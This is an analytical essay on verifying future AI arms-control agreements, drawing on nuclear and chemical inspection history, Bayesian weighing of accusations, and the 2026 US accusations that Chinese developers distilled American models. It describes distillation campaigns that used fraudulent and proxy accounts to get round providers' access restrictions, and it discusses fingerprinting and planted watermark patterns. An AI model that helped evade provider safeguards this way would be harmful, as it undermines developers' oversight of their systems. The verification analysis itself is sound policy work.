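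These five cases were chosen for their different outcomes, so the two failed accusations don't imply a 40% error rate for national accusations in general. Estimating the actual rate would require a list of every accusation, including those that governments raised in private and dropped, and some way to count the violations that nobody noticed.

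## How secrets limit both inspection and accusation

The United States published no flight data to support its accusation about the 9M729 missile, and Russia displayed the missile's container rather than the missile. Russia probably did this because it was guilty. But a state may also have good reasons to keep inspectors out when it has broken no rule, or to withhold evidence when its accusation is sound.

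### Why an innocent state might refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive, so both sides would gain from a deal that kept the same balance of power for less money. Yet such deals are rare, and the usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked. They argue that states refuse because access that reveals compliance can also reveal weaknesses.

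Their model has two states, which they also happen to call A and B. In each period, A either offers B peaceful terms or takes costly action against it, such as sanctions, an invasion or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to try to arm in secret. Leaving out a small adjustment for the passage of time, B keeps the deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

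Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what success would be worth to B compared with being punished, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if A catches it, and also if the attempt succeeds, because A then learns of the new weapon.

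Suppose G is 60, S is 10 and k is 1, in arbitrary units. If B has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, A needs at least a 44% chance of detecting the attempt. If B's chance rises to 15%, A needs at least 76%. A therefore has to watch B more closely when B can cheat faster, as a country with skilled AI developers probably could.

If satellites and spies give A a high enough chance of catching B cheating, A doesn't need inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, but A must not learn so much that it would rather attack B than keep the deal. If A needs more monitoring than B can safely allow, they can't make a deal.

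In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. B could allow enough access to make detection certain. Certain detection is plausible for battleships but not for AI capability, since testers with complete access to a model may still miss something it can do. A capability limit could therefore fail even if B had no other secrets.

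Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in historical negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count. They did not limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might disclose how far its stocks of war material had fallen. British officials worried about France finding out, as well as enemies, because France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government whose AI developers had fallen behind might be equally reluctant to let its allies know.

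In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, then realised it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might have learned about its stealth technology and manufacturing methods. The final treaty allowed much narrower access, with a sensor at the factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Inspectors also told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable measure of an AI system's potential for harm that all experts would accept.

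The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, which shows how large the cases were but not how often fear of spying prevented a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks analysts should first ask why adversaries would negotiate at all. Coe and Vaynman reply to a similar objection about domestic politics by arguing that hawks can block deals only because the other side can't safely accept the inspections the hawks demand. This is convincing for hawks who sincerely want inspections, but not for politicians who ask for them because they expect a refusal.

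### Spying through the UN commission in Iraq

UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on the same governments for intelligence. One of them, the United States, was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein.

Weapons inspections in Iraq were especially dangerous for Saddam Hussein because of what the inspectors targeted. The Special Security Organisation hid weapons programmes from them and was also responsible for his personal safety. The palaces he lived in were large enough to conceal weapons work. An inspector who learned how guards moved documents might also learn how they moved the president.

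Some of the spying is well established. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams. UNSCOM itself also listened to Iraqi communications, with American help, to find out how Iraq was hiding things. American officials acknowledged this help when newspapers reported it in January 1999. That March, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden its own listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras, and had used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM.

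Accounts differ on how far the Americans went and who knew. Coe and Vaynman say only that the CIA "reportedly" used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Scott Ritter, a former senior inspector, accused UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, of letting the United States take over the eavesdropping, which Butler denied. American officials said they had been helping to find weapons, not to overthrow Saddam. But Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States had pressed for information about Saddam's whereabouts.

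Iraq's fear was therefore reasonable even if some of the accusations were wrong. In captured recordings, Saddam and his advisers discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to the palaces, the security organisation or similar sites. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested Iraq might be protecting the regime. If B kept inspectors out of a data centre used by its security service, A could easily make the same mistake.

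Coe and Vaynman reject the Iraq Survey Group's explanation that Saddam let doubts persist partly to deter Iran. Their claim that no evidence supports it seems too strong, because Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried about inspectors showing Iran where to strike. This was still a fear of what inspections would reveal, but to a different enemy. Coe and Vaynman also claim that war would have been avoided if Iraq could have safely accepted full inspections. But inspectors had good access in early 2003, including to palaces, and the United States invaded anyway.

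An independent inspectorate could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state has complied, but both sides have to believe that it won't leak. UNSCOM's successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll, and Hans Blix insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. An AI inspectorate would be tempted to borrow engineers from the leading developers, and those engineers would later return to jobs where their inside knowledge would be valuable.

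### Why an accuser hides its evidence

Suppose A intercepts a message from a manager at B's laboratory ordering engineers to split a training run into four. If A publishes the message, B will change its communications and may find A's source. If A keeps it secret, other governments have little reason to believe its accusation.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments will share more intelligence with an international organisation if it can study and act on that intelligence without circulating it widely. They tested this with new data on intelligence given to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They report that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

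The effect on the number of suspected facilities is harder to believe than the effect on sharing. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA became more willing to use intelligence, but the Cold War was also ending, satellites were improving, and many states later gave inspectors broader rights. Any of these changes could have reduced the number.

The same approach has worked outside arms control. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson use evidence of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia as an example. The tribunal's rules let a government give prosecutors information in confidence to help them find new evidence. Prosecutors could not disclose the information without that government's consent.

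An AI agency could handle some tips in a similar way. Suppose it inspects a random 20 of B's 200 declared data centres each month. If A reports a suspicion about one of them, the agency can add it to the next month's list, and B won't know whether the inspectors came because of a tip or by chance. But this doesn't work for an undeclared site, because B would learn from the inspectors' arrival that somebody knew about it, even if they never mentioned A.

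A secretive agency also gives well-informed governments influence over what it investigates. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and critics say the agency shows bias by scrutinizing Iran more closely than Pakistan. Part of the difference exists because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so accepts inspections only at certain sites. Still, an AI agency that depended on American tips would probably find more Chinese violations than American ones, even if both countries cheated equally.

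In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to effective verification, but notes that it is risky for both the government that shares and the inspection agency. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would make such sharing harder, because its technical body could not withhold any information from the US or Chinese government.

### What AI inspectors could take away

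Unlike a warhead inspection, an inspection of an AI model could let the inspector leave with the model itself, by copying its trained parameters. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. B would also want to protect its training data and algorithms. An inspector who understood a new training method could take that knowledge away without copying anything.

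Baker and colleagues count any unauthorised access as a leak, even if the information never becomes public. This definition makes sense between rivals, since a stolen model may be more useful to the thief if nobody else has it.

Daley explains that computing records might reveal a lot, though they look more harmless. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable B's computing is. Network data might identify the sites that support military work. A could combine the records with satellite images, job adverts and research papers, and could keep them until better AI could analyse them.

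Daley thinks this could create a vicious circle. B fears spying, so it provides less data. A then becomes less certain and demands more access, which makes B more afraid. Better analysis can make this worse, because a system that is better at detecting a banned run is also better at working out B's other secrets.

### Separating the answer from the secret

Managed access is the oldest way to protect secrets during an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. Under similar rules, AI inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not check what the chips had been doing, because the host could log off the computers they need to examine.

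The IAEA tried a strict form of managed access in 2015 at Parchin, an Iranian military site. Iranian technicians took the swabs while the agency monitored them with cameras, which critics called self-inspection. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to establish what had happened. Iran had also altered the site extensively beforehand. The arrangement produced samples from a place that Iran had refused to open for years, but it left Iran in control of much of the process.

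The hardware approach described earlier, in which a sealed-off part of a chip runs a test without revealing either side's secrets, is what the industry calls confidential computing. Testers need this protection as well as developers, because a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain dangerous information. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of this approach by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

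Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to start checking commercial models, but also doubts whether it could withstand an attack by the United States or China. The demonstration can't settle that question, because its participants were cooperating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with which Harack is affiliated, likewise doubts that industry will reach the level of security states demand in arms control.

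For more sensitive work, he proposes combining two tools:

1. While B trains a model, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are digital fingerprints that identify the data without revealing it.
2. B later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that A and B both oversee.
3. Computers there check that the data matches the fingerprints and run the agreed tests.
4. Only the results leave the building.

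This would stop B from later substituting a harmless model, provided that A could trust the hardware making the fingerprints. But A would learn nothing about runs on chips that didn't make fingerprints. B would also have to bring its most valuable model into a building that A helped to guard, and nobody has shown that rival states would accept that.

Simpler devices would reveal less. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing equipment. These could report how much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but not what they were computing, which makes them safer for B but less useful to A. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a more ambitious system that could be added quickly to existing data centres. It would control where information can go, so the two sides would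 not need chips they both trusted, and would rely on network taps, repeated computations and physical monitoring. The working paper does not establish that the system could withstand an attack by a state.

Daley says all these tools need "filterability", meaning that the inspectors' system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and B should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He wants engineers to test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.

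Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Suppose A knows that B's training run used between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, and may repeatedly ask whether it exceeded a size of A's choosing. By halving the range on a logarithmic scale each time, A could determine the size to within 1% with ten questions. A treaty would therefore have to fix both the threshold and the number of questions. Daily answers about whether a cluster was training would similarly reveal the timing of B's research.

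Daley cites one study that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he does not describe the tasks or give the results. He cautions that the study does not show that filtering would work for a whole treaty system facing a hostile state, a possibility he calls "conjecture". Even if it did work, filtering could not stop A's intelligence services from drawing conclusions from their own sources.

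Of these tools, only managed access has been used between adversaries, and that was at nuclear and chemical sites rather than data centres. The others have been demonstrated at most. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was fairly optimistic that preparation could make AI verification no harder than the nuclear verification that states have managed before. But that preparation included secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, which remain unproven. According to an article from Uppsala University (2026), checks on frontier models are likely to remain selective because deep access to systems and training data is harder to justify than the access in earlier treaties, though strong political support could change this.

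States could also reduce the problem by keeping military and commercial computing in separate buildings, so that inspectors in the commercial ones would see fewer secrets. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman describe the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as providing for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They think such a gap can be worth accepting if the alternative is no deal. The gap would be larger for AI, because the same chips can do military or commercial work. If B exempted its military data centres from inspection, it could carry out the 290-day run in one of them.

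## Whether one government's evidence can settle a compliance dispute

If B carried out its 290-day run in a military data centre that the treaty exempted, inspectors would have nothing to report. A's accusation would rest on what its own agencies had learned, and whether that was enough would depend on whom A had to convince.

A's own government is the easiest audience to convince. It has seen the raw intelligence, and it doesn't need anyone else's agreement to act. Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw after a few months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the INF Treaty under such a clause.

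A's allies see less of the evidence, often in a closed briefing, and they can be hard to persuade too. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, writes that the yellow rain accusation led many American allies to conclude that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. The Clinton administration later struggled to persuade other countries that Iran had secret weapons programmes, or that a Sudanese medicine factory it had bombed was involved in weapons work. But Roberts warns that governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to help punish the accused. Their stated doubts are therefore an imperfect guide to the quality of the evidence.

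When government A accuses government B of a violation, the hardest audiences to convince are B itself and undecided states such as C. B already knows what it did, so A's evidence can only make B's denials harder to maintain. C has to choose between the accounts of two governments it may not trust, using whatever evidence A can publish.

### The dispute in numbers

We can illustrate the difference between these audiences with invented numbers. Suppose everyone initially sees a 10% chance that B carried out an undeclared run, or odds of 1 to 9. An accusation multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the accusation if B is guilty divided by its probability if B is innocent.

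A's allies think A would accuse a guilty B 90% of the time and an innocent B 22.5% of the time. To them, an accusation is 4 times as likely if B is guilty, so it raises the odds of guilt to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. C agrees about the guilty case but thinks A would accuse an innocent B half the time, through honest error or because the accusation would be useful. For C the ratio is only 1.8, so the probability rises to about 17%. The two estimates differ only because C thinks A is more likely to accuse an innocent B.

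Then an independent inspectorate reports a violation. Suppose it would do so 70% of the time if B were guilty and 5% of the time if B were innocent, a ratio of 14. C's odds that B is guilty rise from 0.2 to 2.8, a probability of about 74%.

| Audience | Evidence | Ratio | Chance that B is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's government | Raw intelligence | 36 | 80% |
| A's allies | A's accusation | 4 | 31% |
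| C | A's accusation | 1.8 | 17% |
| C | The accusation, and B refuses access | 1.8 × 2 | 29% |
| C | The accusation and an independent finding | 1.8 × 14 | 74% |

C can multiply the two ratios only if the inspectors' errors are independent of A's. If the inspectors relied on A's intercepts or borrowed A's engineers, they might repeat A's mistake. If that reduced the inspectors' ratio from 14 to 3, C would reach only about 38%.

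B might also refuse to let the inspectors in. A guilty B would probably refuse, say 90% of the time, but an innocent B with secrets to protect might refuse 45% of the time. A refusal is then twice as likely from a guilty B as from an innocent one, and it raises C's estimate of the chance that B is guilty from 17% to 29%. If better managed access meant that an innocent B would refuse only 15% of the time, a refusal would be six times as likely from a guilty B, and it would raise C's estimate to about 55%. Protecting a host's secrets therefore also leaves a guilty state with fewer excuses for refusing.

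The result also depends on how likely C thought it was that B was cheating before hearing any evidence. If C had started at 1%, the accusation and the independent finding together would raise its estimate to only about 20%. If B had cheated before and C had started at 50%, A's accusation alone would raise the estimate to 64%.

How sure C needs to be that B broke the rules depends on what A is asking for. If C thinks punishing an innocent B would do twice as much harm as letting a violation pass, it should support sanctions only if it is at least 67% sure. Inspecting an innocent B does much less harm. If C thinks it does a tenth as much harm as letting a violation pass, it should support an inspection if it is more than about 9% sure. On these numbers, A's evidence is strong enough to justify an inspection but far too weak to justify sanctions.

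### Who has judged compliance

Treaties have given the job of judging compliance to very different bodies, and some treaties gave a country like C no part in it. The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission had no neutral members and took no votes, so it could act only when both governments agreed. It could still resolve misunderstandings. When Soviet officials complained that American shelters over missile silos hid the silos from satellites, the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. But the commission could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, because one side would have had to admit a violation.

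At the IAEA, the 35 governments on the Board decide whether the inspectors' findings amount to non-compliance, by a simple majority if necessary. The Board can then report the state to the Security Council, which Roberts describes as the court of last resort for several treaties. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty. If A and B were the United States and China, the process would end there, because each has a veto.

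No member of the OPCW has a veto. All members can vote on suspending a state's rights, and a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. In 2021, about 85% of those voting chose to suspend Syria's rights. But suspension is a mild punishment, and for anything harsher the members would again have to turn to the United Nations.

The nuclear test-ban treaty has the most useful arrangement for national evidence. A government could support its request for an inspection with data from its own satellites and sensors, if it collected the data in line with international law. The Executive Council would then have 96 hours to decide. Approval takes 30 of the 51 votes, so if A had 12 reliable allies on such a council and B had 10, A would have to persuade 18 of the 29 undecided members. But they would be voting only on whether to inspect, and a 17% chance of a violation might be enough to justify that.

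Some governments might still abstain, whatever the evidence. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian members in Iraq's. A country has little reason to antagonize a violator whose cheating doesn't threaten it. An AI model that could attack computers anywhere might worry more governments than a distant reactor did, but not if they expected B to use it only against A.

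### After detection

Even a convinced council may do nothing. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined this problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" He had argued a year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

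He doubted that world opinion would impose those consequences, because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on bold ones. He also expected them to be hard to sustain, because the injured country might have other plans it did not want to jeopardize.

Iklé's point about military responses applies directly to AI. The injured country could respond by restoring the position it would have had without the agreement, but Iklé thought this would deter very little, because the cheat would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught. In the deterrence formula used earlier, B's loss L would be zero, so B would expect to gain from cheating at any chance of detection below 100%. If A responded to B's secret run only by starting a large run of its own, B would have gained a head start without losing anything. To deter B, A would have to be ready to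 do more than catch up, which would be expensive and would make the race more dangerous.

A democracy can make that sacrifice only with the support of its voters and allies. Iklé therefore wanted the public to regard evidence of a violation as "authoritative and impartial" (quoted in Roberts). Few people outside A would consider A's intercepts impartial, even if they were authoritative.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied the related problem of who decides whether verification is good enough. Daley draws on her history of nuclear verification, which treats "adequate" verification as a political choice. The detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates of instruments narrow the options, but governments still have to choose. In the American debate over a complete nuclear test ban, for example, both sides knew that a large underground chamber could muffle an explosion. Opponents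 assumed the best conditions for cheating, while supporters emphasised how hard the chamber would be to build and what would happen to a country caught using one.

The same applies to the numbers above. Engineers might establish that an inspection has a ratio of 14, but they can't tell C whether to require 67% or 90% before it supports sanctions. If C requires 90%, even the independent finding isn't enough. Opponents of a treaty can exploit the choice of threshold by demanding too much certainty, and supporters can also settle for too little.

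### The distillation accusations

The United States and China have been in a similar dispute since early 2026, although no treaty is involved. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of secretly distilling American models on a large scale, against the owners' terms of use. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers commonly do it with their own models to make cheaper versions.

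On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The White House followed in April with a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", ASIS International reported.

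The US government made its first detailed accusation about a single model in July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In a post quoted by NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, but he did not publish the information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" from American models in Chinese ones, but his department did not explain what these were, according to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg's *Разследване*.

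Critics immediately objected to the dates. Anthropic had made Fable public on 1 July, about two weeks before K3 appeared. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a post in which Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, also thought the time was too short. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation mostly passes on a model's style, while Fable's level of ability requires reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on a huge scale.

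These objections are strong against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but weaker against Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used Fable in developing K3. A company could train most of a model over several months and add a rival's outputs in the last few days. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

### What the security agencies published

On 8 September, three American agencies issued a much longer accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), names six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government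 awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement. They also list the American models each company allegedly used. For example, they say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

The lists make the accusation specific enough to check, and DeepSeek's list conflicts with the agencies' timeline. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the dozen includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the campaign would still have had to continue beyond mid-2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that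 OpenAI published for anyone to use.

These look like drafting errors rather than signs that the agencies invented the campaign, but they matter because an outsider can check very little else. The passages about DeepSeek and Moonshot include no logs, account records or sample outputs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies do describe warning signs, such as accounts that run continuously or reach their maximum use as soon as they open. These signs would help an American company notice a campaign, but they don't show who was behind it.

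In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeated the accusation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Their evidence included the September advisory, classified briefings and conversations with American developers, and part of their report is classified.

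An outsider has now heard from the companies, the White House, the security agencies and Congress, but shouldn't count them as four separate pieces of evidence. Suppose C gave each of three accusations a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If the accusations were independent, together they would raise C's estimate from 10% to about 39%. If all three came from the same account records at Anthropic and OpenAI, the estimate should rise only to about 17%. The agencies may well have intelligence of their own, but C can't tell from what they have published.

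### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, the state-run *Global Times* reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry said distillation was a common and neutral practice, that American companies did it too, and that China would respond if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast. Moonshot declined to comment, according to *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) in The New Indian Express.

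The Commerce Ministry argued both that the accusations are groundless, meaning the companies didn't do what they were accused of, and that distillation is common practice, meaning they may have done it but broke no rule. The second argument has some force. According to Punto Informatico, Elon Musk has testified that his own AI company distilled OpenAI's models and that the practice is common in the industry. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios accepts some distillation as legitimate and objects to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing American technology. No international agreement defines which distillation is legitimate, so even if both governments accepted the same count of exchanges, they could still disagree about whether anyone had done wrong.

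### What outsiders could check

K3's own answers provide some evidence. Soon after its release, users shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, published a statistical analysis that found K3 calling itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. His analysis is the closest thing so far to an independent check, and it suggests that K3's training data contained a good deal of text written by Claude. It can't show which version of Claude wrote that text, or whether Moonshot got it through fraudulent accounts, other people's published collections or the open web.

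The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another clue that K3 may have been trained on Claude's answers. K3 does well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few good hacking examples to learn from. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. The British and American institutes that tested K3 did not themselves conclude that it had learned from Claude.

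One better test, DistillTrace, comes from *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Testers put the same questions to the suspect model and several reference models. They then measure the probability that the alleged teacher assigns to each answer, because a student model tends to write what its teacher would have written. They convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), so that 0.8 becomes 1.39 and 0.6 becomes 0.41. If the suspect's answers consistently score higher than the reference models' answers, a statistical test gives the likelihood of seeing such a difference by chance. The reference models are essential because every competent model will write a predictable answer to an easy question.

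Anyone can collect answers from K3, because Moonshot published its weights. But only Anthropic can calculate the probability that Claude would give those answers, and Anthropic is one of the accusers. Testers could mix K3's answers with those of other models and remove the labels, so that Anthropic would not know which scores would help its case.

A developer could also plant evidence in its own model in advance. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers gave a model a hidden pattern that appeared when it answered school mathematics problems, then trained other models on its outputs. When only 50 of the 1,000 training examples were mathematics problems, the student model showed the pattern in 57 of 100 test questions, well above the 22 needed for a positive result. With no mathematics examples, it showed the pattern in none. Bessent's "watermarks" may be such patterns. In that case,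 an American company could prove it if it had given a neutral party a description of the pattern before K3's release. But the experiment was much smaller than the training of a frontier model, and months of further training might remove the pattern.

A third test is easier to repeat, but it helps identify the base model a developer started from, not the model whose answers the developer copied. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that two models are likely to produce in response to 250 fixed prompts. Among 32 open-weight models, the average similarity was 0.39 for models built on the same base and 0.22 for unrelated pairs. The test also ranked the correct base first or second for all five models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's outputs. However, it requires access to a model's internal state, which outsiders don't have for Claude. The test would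 be more useful to an inspector checking whether B's published model was a modified version of one B had declared.

The accusation is really several claims, and they deserve different amounts of belief.

| Claim | Public evidence | What others would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies queried American models in secret on a large scale | American companies' own counts | Account records |
| K3 learned from Claude's outputs | K3 sometimes calls itself Claude | K3's weights and scores from Claude |
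| Distillation is the core of Chinese AI development | The agencies' judgement | Training records from Chinese companies |
| The Chinese government probably knew | The agencies' judgement | Secret intelligence |

The first two are probably true. Even some critics of the July accusation think that Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models, and China's defence that everyone does it also suggests that distillation took place. The third goes well beyond the public evidence, and Lambert's argument counts against it. C has almost no evidence for the fourth.

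Much of the opposition inside the United States was about the remedy rather than the evidence. In July, 179 start-ups asked the administration not to ban or strictly limit foreign models, and companies including Microsoft and Meta asked for a legal and commercial solution instead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure over China’s AI surge amid ‘distillation’ accusations*. Iklé would have recognised the problem that a severe punishment would also hurt the injured country, because many American companies use Chinese models.

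### When others can use national evidence

A government can make its evidence more useful to others without handing over everything it knows. It first needs data that somebody outside the government can examine. In the distillation dispute, Anthropic could give a small panel a random sample of the 16 million exchanges and the account records that link them to DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Daley suggests a panel of this kind for sensitive tests of verification technology, with members whom both sides trust or who have security clearance. The methods would stay secret, but the panel would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. The same arrangement could work for accusations, but only if B had a say in choosing the members, because a panel of A's own cleared experts would at best persuade A's allies.

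Others also need to be able to repeat the test. Daley wants independent replication, disclosed funding and agreement beforehand on what kind of cheating the test is meant to catch. For K3, a laboratory in a country like C could choose the questions and reference models, send Anthropic the unlabelled answers, and run the statistics itself. As with the yellow rain samples, the test would need controls, in this case models known not to have learned from Claude.

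B also needs a chance to answer before anyone votes. The test-ban treaty gives an accused state 48 hours to explain a suspicious event when another member asks, and an AI treaty could do something similar. If DeepSeek had seen a draft of the September advisory, it would have pointed out the dates. The agencies could then have corrected the list or explained it, and their case would have been stronger. The right of reply needs a deadline, because otherwise B could use it to delay the vote until its training run was finished.

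Finally, the parties have to agree on thresholds before a case arises. A statistical test needs a cutoff for what counts as proof. If testers examined 20 innocent models and treated any result with less than a 5% likelihood of arising by chance as proof of copying, they would wrongly accuse one on average. The rule needs a threshold too, such as the number of exchanges that turns ordinary use into a violation. Daley thinks the parties should also agree on the consequences in advance, which would answer part of Iklé's question. These would start with closer inspection and move up to suspending access to each other's markets.

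None of this would make C trust A, but C would not need to trust A as much. Suppose C's own laboratory could repeat A's test, and this raised the ratio of A's evidence from 1.8 to 9. C would then put the chance that B was guilty at 50%, which is far above the 9% it needed to support an inspection but below the 67% it needed to support sanctions.
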